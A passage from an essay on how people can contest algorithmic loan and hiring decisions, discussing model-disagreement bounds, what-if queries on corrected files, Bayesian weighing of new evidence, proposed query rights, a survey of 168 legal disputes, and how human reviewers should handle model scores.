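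The bound describes how often the lender's training process would produce a model that is wrong about the applicant, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong.

| Applicant | Models that approve | Models that refuse | Estimated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 38 | 62 | 0.38 |
| Another | 62 | 38 | 0.38 |
| A third | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Our applicant and the other applicant have the same bound, but the other has a much better case for contesting the refusal. Suppose the majority of models is right in 80% of cases with splits like these. Then there is a 20% chance that refusing our applicant was wrong, and an 80% chance that refusing the other was. A lender should therefore disclose the whole split and not just the bound.

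The third applicant learns very little. All 100 models were trained on data from the same past customers, so they could all have learned the same improper pattern. They would also all have received the same file, so a stranger's missed payment in it could have affected every model's output.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations report this information to the people they decide about. They want the organisation to sample the set at random, without reference to the person's data, so that it can't pick models that agree. But the organisation still defines the process it samples from, and if it fixes nearly every choice in advance, the models will rarely disagree.

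Revolut's researchers needed only a couple of minutes to fit a linear model to finished embeddings, so a lender could quickly produce 100 versions of that last step. Retraining the large network underneath 100 times would take far more computation. But the 100 linear models would all share one embedding, so comparing them would miss any disagreement that comes from training the network.

In an appeal, a split among models is most like a complaint about unequal treatment, because an applicant with an identical file might have got the loan if the lender had trained its model on a different day. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can justify a reversal. A split of 38 to 62 seems enough to start a review, but it is a weak reason to reverse the refusal when most of the models also refuse the loan.

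### Corrected files and what-if queries

Theorem 4 takes the file as accurate and questions the model. Theorem 5 takes the model as correct and questions the file. Suppose the applicant proves that her true data are $x$, while the lender's file contains $\tilde{x}$. If

$$\hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x}),$$

then the lender's decision was wrong given her true data. The proof takes one step. The model is right about $x$, and the lender decided the opposite because it used $\tilde{x}$.

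The applicant therefore needs proof of the error and a what-if query, a request to rerun the model on inputs she has chosen or corrected. She can prove that the missed payment is her namesake's. The query then gives her a score of 0.32, which is enough for approval.

If the lender questioned its model's reliability, she could ask the lender to run her corrected file through all 100 models. If 91 approved her, her case would no longer depend on one model being right.

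A model like nuFormer accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so a query that deletes a transaction from a long raw history also makes room for an older one, and the new score reflects both changes. The lender should keep the older transaction out or report its effect separately. It also has to run the query on the version of the model that made the decision. Stewart proposes that if an organisation has not kept that version, the dispute should start with a presumption in the person's favour.

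Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to such queries, because a right to an explanation can include anything that helps them understand how the organisation reached the decision. But the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gave the person no right to choose which change the company tests.

### Evidence the model never considered

Sometimes the file is accurate and the model is sound, but the applicant has relevant information that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues call this information overruling evidence if it would change the correct decision. In their example, a school accuses a student of cheating because of her submitted answers, and she produces her handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

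Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence must be. Suppose a model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.35, the lender requires more than 0.42, and she has just signed a permanent contract with a new employer. Then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{contract} \mid \text{repays},\, x)}{P(\text{contract} \mid \text{defaults},\, x)}.$$

Her old odds of repaying are 0.35 to 0.65, or 0.54. If, among people with records like hers, those who repay are twice as likely to have such a contract as those who default, her odds double to 1.08, a probability of 0.52, and she should get the loan. A ratio of 1.35 instead of two would be enough, because she was close to the threshold. Someone whom the model gave a 10% chance of repaying would need a ratio of about 6.5.

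Lenders will rarely have measured this ratio, so the applicant has to argue for it. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly in general or is uncertain about her in particular. Disagreement among equally good models is a sign of that uncertainty, so she could cite the 38 approvals when asking the lender to consider her contract.

Learned features add a risk of counting the same fact twice. If an applicant's new employer has already paid her once, the model may have counted her improved income from that deposit, and her employment contract would then add less than she thinks. A points card with no entry for employment would show that the job had not been counted. With an embedding, the lender can run a what-if query that removes the deposit. If her score hardly changes, the model made little use of the deposit, and the lender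 cannot reasonably dismiss the contract as already counted.

### Letting the affected person choose

An applicant who can prove an error needs only one query to the model, but one who does not know what went wrong has to search for it. Huang and Grote propose letting people make a limited number of queries themselves, so that the organisation cannot choose only harmless ones. Kyle Behm, for example, could have tested whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have.

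Huang and Grote see two difficulties. First, people may not know which of their circumstances matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows everything about her own life but cannot tell the doctor what is relevant, and they suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help people choose their queries. Second, people must decide how to use a small number of queries. A person could start with her most plausible suspicion, or spread her queries over different types of fact, such as demographic and financial ones.

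They also suggest giving people a summary of the features that matter most to the model on average. This would work for a points card, but a lender whose model uses an embedding has no such list. A case worker who has helped many of that lender's customers might be more useful, because they would know from experience which records tend to change its scores.

Stewart sets out a similar right in more detail. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access and could make up to 50 queries. The organisation would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each query, but would not disclose how the model works. In an invented example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test that requires 0.60, then tries four changes, one at a time.

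| Change to Maria's application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Graduation year 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |
| "Extensive" experience instead of "25 years" | 0.64 |
| Newer software tools instead of older ones | 0.69 |

Under Stewart's proposal, Maria could appeal by pointing to any change that should not matter but would have reversed the decision, or moved her rank far enough. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might be able to do so for the change involving newer tools, because experience with them is a different qualification. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should not matter, and leaves the question to regulators and adjudicators.

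Maria can test the effect of her name because it appears in her application, but our loan applicant cannot test the effect of her marital status because her file does not record it. What-if queries therefore work much better for wrong facts than for improper criteria that a model has learned indirectly.

### Gaming, secrecy, privacy and cost

Organisations have reasons to resist such a right. An applicant who discovers that payments to bars lower her score could start paying in cash, which would raise the score without making her more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adapt, so queries could deepen inequality.

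Stewart replies that the predicted gaming never happened with fair housing tests, which the United States has allowed since 1968. In these tests, testers submit applications that differ only in a protected characteristic. The comparison is imperfect because a tester learns whether a landlord discriminates, while a borrower just below the threshold could learn which harmless change would get her approved. Letting her query only entries that she disputes or has good reason to challenge would reduce this risk, but it would also make unexpected problems harder to find. For fraud detection, where people have a stronger motive to game the system, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the queries.

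Trade secrets are a weaker objection to queries about learned models than to queries about simple ones. If a points card has four entries and the lender returns exact scores, an applicant could work out most of the card by changing one entry at a time. Fifty queries would reveal very little about a network that reads 2,048 tokens. Competitors could learn more by pooling queries from many applicants, so Stewart suggests monitoring for coordinated patterns and limiting each person to ten queries a month across all their applications. This monthly limit fits badly with the limit of 50 queries per decision, because using all 50 would take five months.

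Privacy also limits how many queries an organisation can allow. According to Huang and Grote, people can sometimes infer sensitive information from the answers, and the methods for preventing such inferences work only if the number of queries is small. But a query that the limit rules out might have exposed the mistake.

Computing costs should be manageable. Stewart notes that about 4% of US consumers with active credit files dispute an entry each year. If the same share of a million refused applicants used all 50 queries, the lender would run its model two million times. Nubank already rescores more than 100 million customers a day. Case workers would be much more expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

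Organisations can also cheat. A lender could program its system to recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and punish any difference in treatment. An applicant can make a simple check herself by resubmitting her original file unchanged. If the score is not −0.60 again, the lender should explain why.

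### What 168 legal disputes show

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, found through legal databases, regulators' enforcement records and journalism. Stewart counted a dispute as a success if it led to a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
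|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The only success without access came in 2021, when California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation people received seemed to make no difference. Four people without access had received detailed explanations, and all four lost.

The selection effects Stewart warns about could arise in several ways. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, and people who get access and find nothing wrong may give up before a court rules. Any of these would produce a gap even if access made no difference.

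The coding adds to the problem. Stewart classified every case alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer about access in 47. That shows consistency, but another researcher might have classified them differently. The paper's tables also differ slightly, with one listing 12 failures without access instead of ten. More seriously, a case could count as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. People with strong cases are more likely to manage that, so the category partly measures how strong the case was.

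Some cases without access also failed for reasons unrelated to access. Stewart's list attributes three defeats of Uber and Lyft drivers to arbitration, which keeps a dispute out of court. The group has only ten failures, so these three affect the result considerably.

All six people who had full access and lost were suing online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, largely protects from liability for what their users post. Some of them had examined the recommendation algorithms in detail, but this did not help them. Similarly, an applicant could prove with a what-if query that a private lender relied on an irrelevant criterion and still lose, because the law may not forbid the lender to use that criterion.

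### What affected people ask for

People also need a forum to review their evidence. Stewart points out that an appeal can fail because no forum exists, because the forum has no clear standards, or because a successful challenge doesn't lead to a correction. Researchers have started to ask people who might have to appeal how the process should work.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter from their own city accusing them of renting out their home illegally and threatening a fine of up to €21,750. They then saw an information sheet about the model behind the accusation, which included the features that had raised their risk score. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not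 used.

The interviewees wanted information that would help them understand the decision and act on it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside parties, to get support from the city and from other people in their position, and to know who was responsible. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision takes cooperation, not just an individual appeal.

The sample is small, the researchers found some participants through posters at their institution and personal contacts, and nobody was facing a real fine. But most of these requests do not depend on how a model represents people. A lender that uses an embedding can still name the responsible manager, let applicants speak to that person and put them in touch with an adviser. An employee could also run what-if queries with the applicant, which would help the applicant understand the decision even though neither could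 name the learned features.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Helping people understand a decision may make them less likely to contest it. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

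| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. According to ResponseSource, most of the effect on trust came from participants feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

The researchers present greater trust as a benefit, and it is one if the ruling was right, because someone who had no case saves time and money by not appealing. But a good explanation should discourage appeals from people the court judged correctly and encourage them from people it judged wrongly. An average cannot show whether that happened. A description of how the AI worked also had almost as much effect as an account of the particular recommendation, which is worrying because a court could send the same description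 to everybody, including people whose files contain mistakes.

The participants imagined their cases, and people with real money or liberty at stake may behave differently. Still, the result gives organisations a reason to offer explanations that sound respectful without revealing errors. So a regulator should not treat a fall in appeals as proof that a lender's explanations have improved. It would learn more by planting known errors in test files and counting how many people can use the explanation to find them.

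### What a reviewer can decide

A reviewer who cannot tell why an embedding counted against an applicant can still check the file, have the model run again and consider new evidence. If none of this reveals a problem, the reviewer can let the refusal stand or set the score aside and make a new decision.

A fresh decision works well when somebody can check the answer. In the Amsterdam scenario, an official would investigate whether the owner had let the home illegally, and the model's reasons for suspecting her would no longer matter. Likewise, an official can check an applicant's income against a benefit's fixed limit. But a reviewer deciding whether a borrower will repay would have to make another prediction, and in the studies Kahneman described, people who overruled a formula usually made its predictions worse.

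Suppose 1,000 refused applicants appeal, and 100 of the refusals were wrong. Reviewers who decide every case afresh reverse 70% of the wrong refusals and 15% of the correct ones, so they correct 70 mistakes and make 135 new ones. Suppose instead that the lender reviews only cases where the applicant brings some evidence of error, and that 60 of the wrongly refused applicants and 40 of the others can do so. At the same rates, reviewers correct 42 mistakes and make six. These invented numbers illustrate why a lender might reasonably ask for evidence first. But it must then give applicants their files and let them run what-if queries, because far fewer than 60 could find evidence without them.

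Deciding again from the same file also repeats any error in it. A loan officer who sees the namesake's missed payment may refuse the applicant just as the model did, so the applicant must be able to add her own evidence.

A fresh decision can help when the model used an improper criterion. If the model learned to penalise unmarried people, a reviewer who ignores the score and applies the lender's written policy can correct the decision for an unmarried applicant, even if nobody has proved what the model did. The model will still penalise unmarried people who do not appeal. If the reviewer also refuses the applicant, she should at least receive the reasons the reviewer relied on. If the reviewer writes that three jobs in one year make her income unreliable, for example, she can show that two of them were with the same employer.

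All this depends on the reviewer not simply following the score. Stewart argues that if a score described as merely advisory influenced the person who decided, the organisation should have to explain why the score responds to irrelevant changes, and that if it had no influence, it is unclear why the organisation uses the model. A lender could answer that it uses scores to approve easy cases quickly and leaves the others to its staff. It would then have to show that the staff judge those cases independently.

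As a precaution, reviewers could record a provisional decision before they see the score. The lender could also test reviewers much as an applicant tests the model, by giving different reviewers the same files with different scores attached. If reviewers approve 40% of the files when the score is just below the threshold but only 10% of the same files when it is far below, the score still determines the outcome of many appeals.
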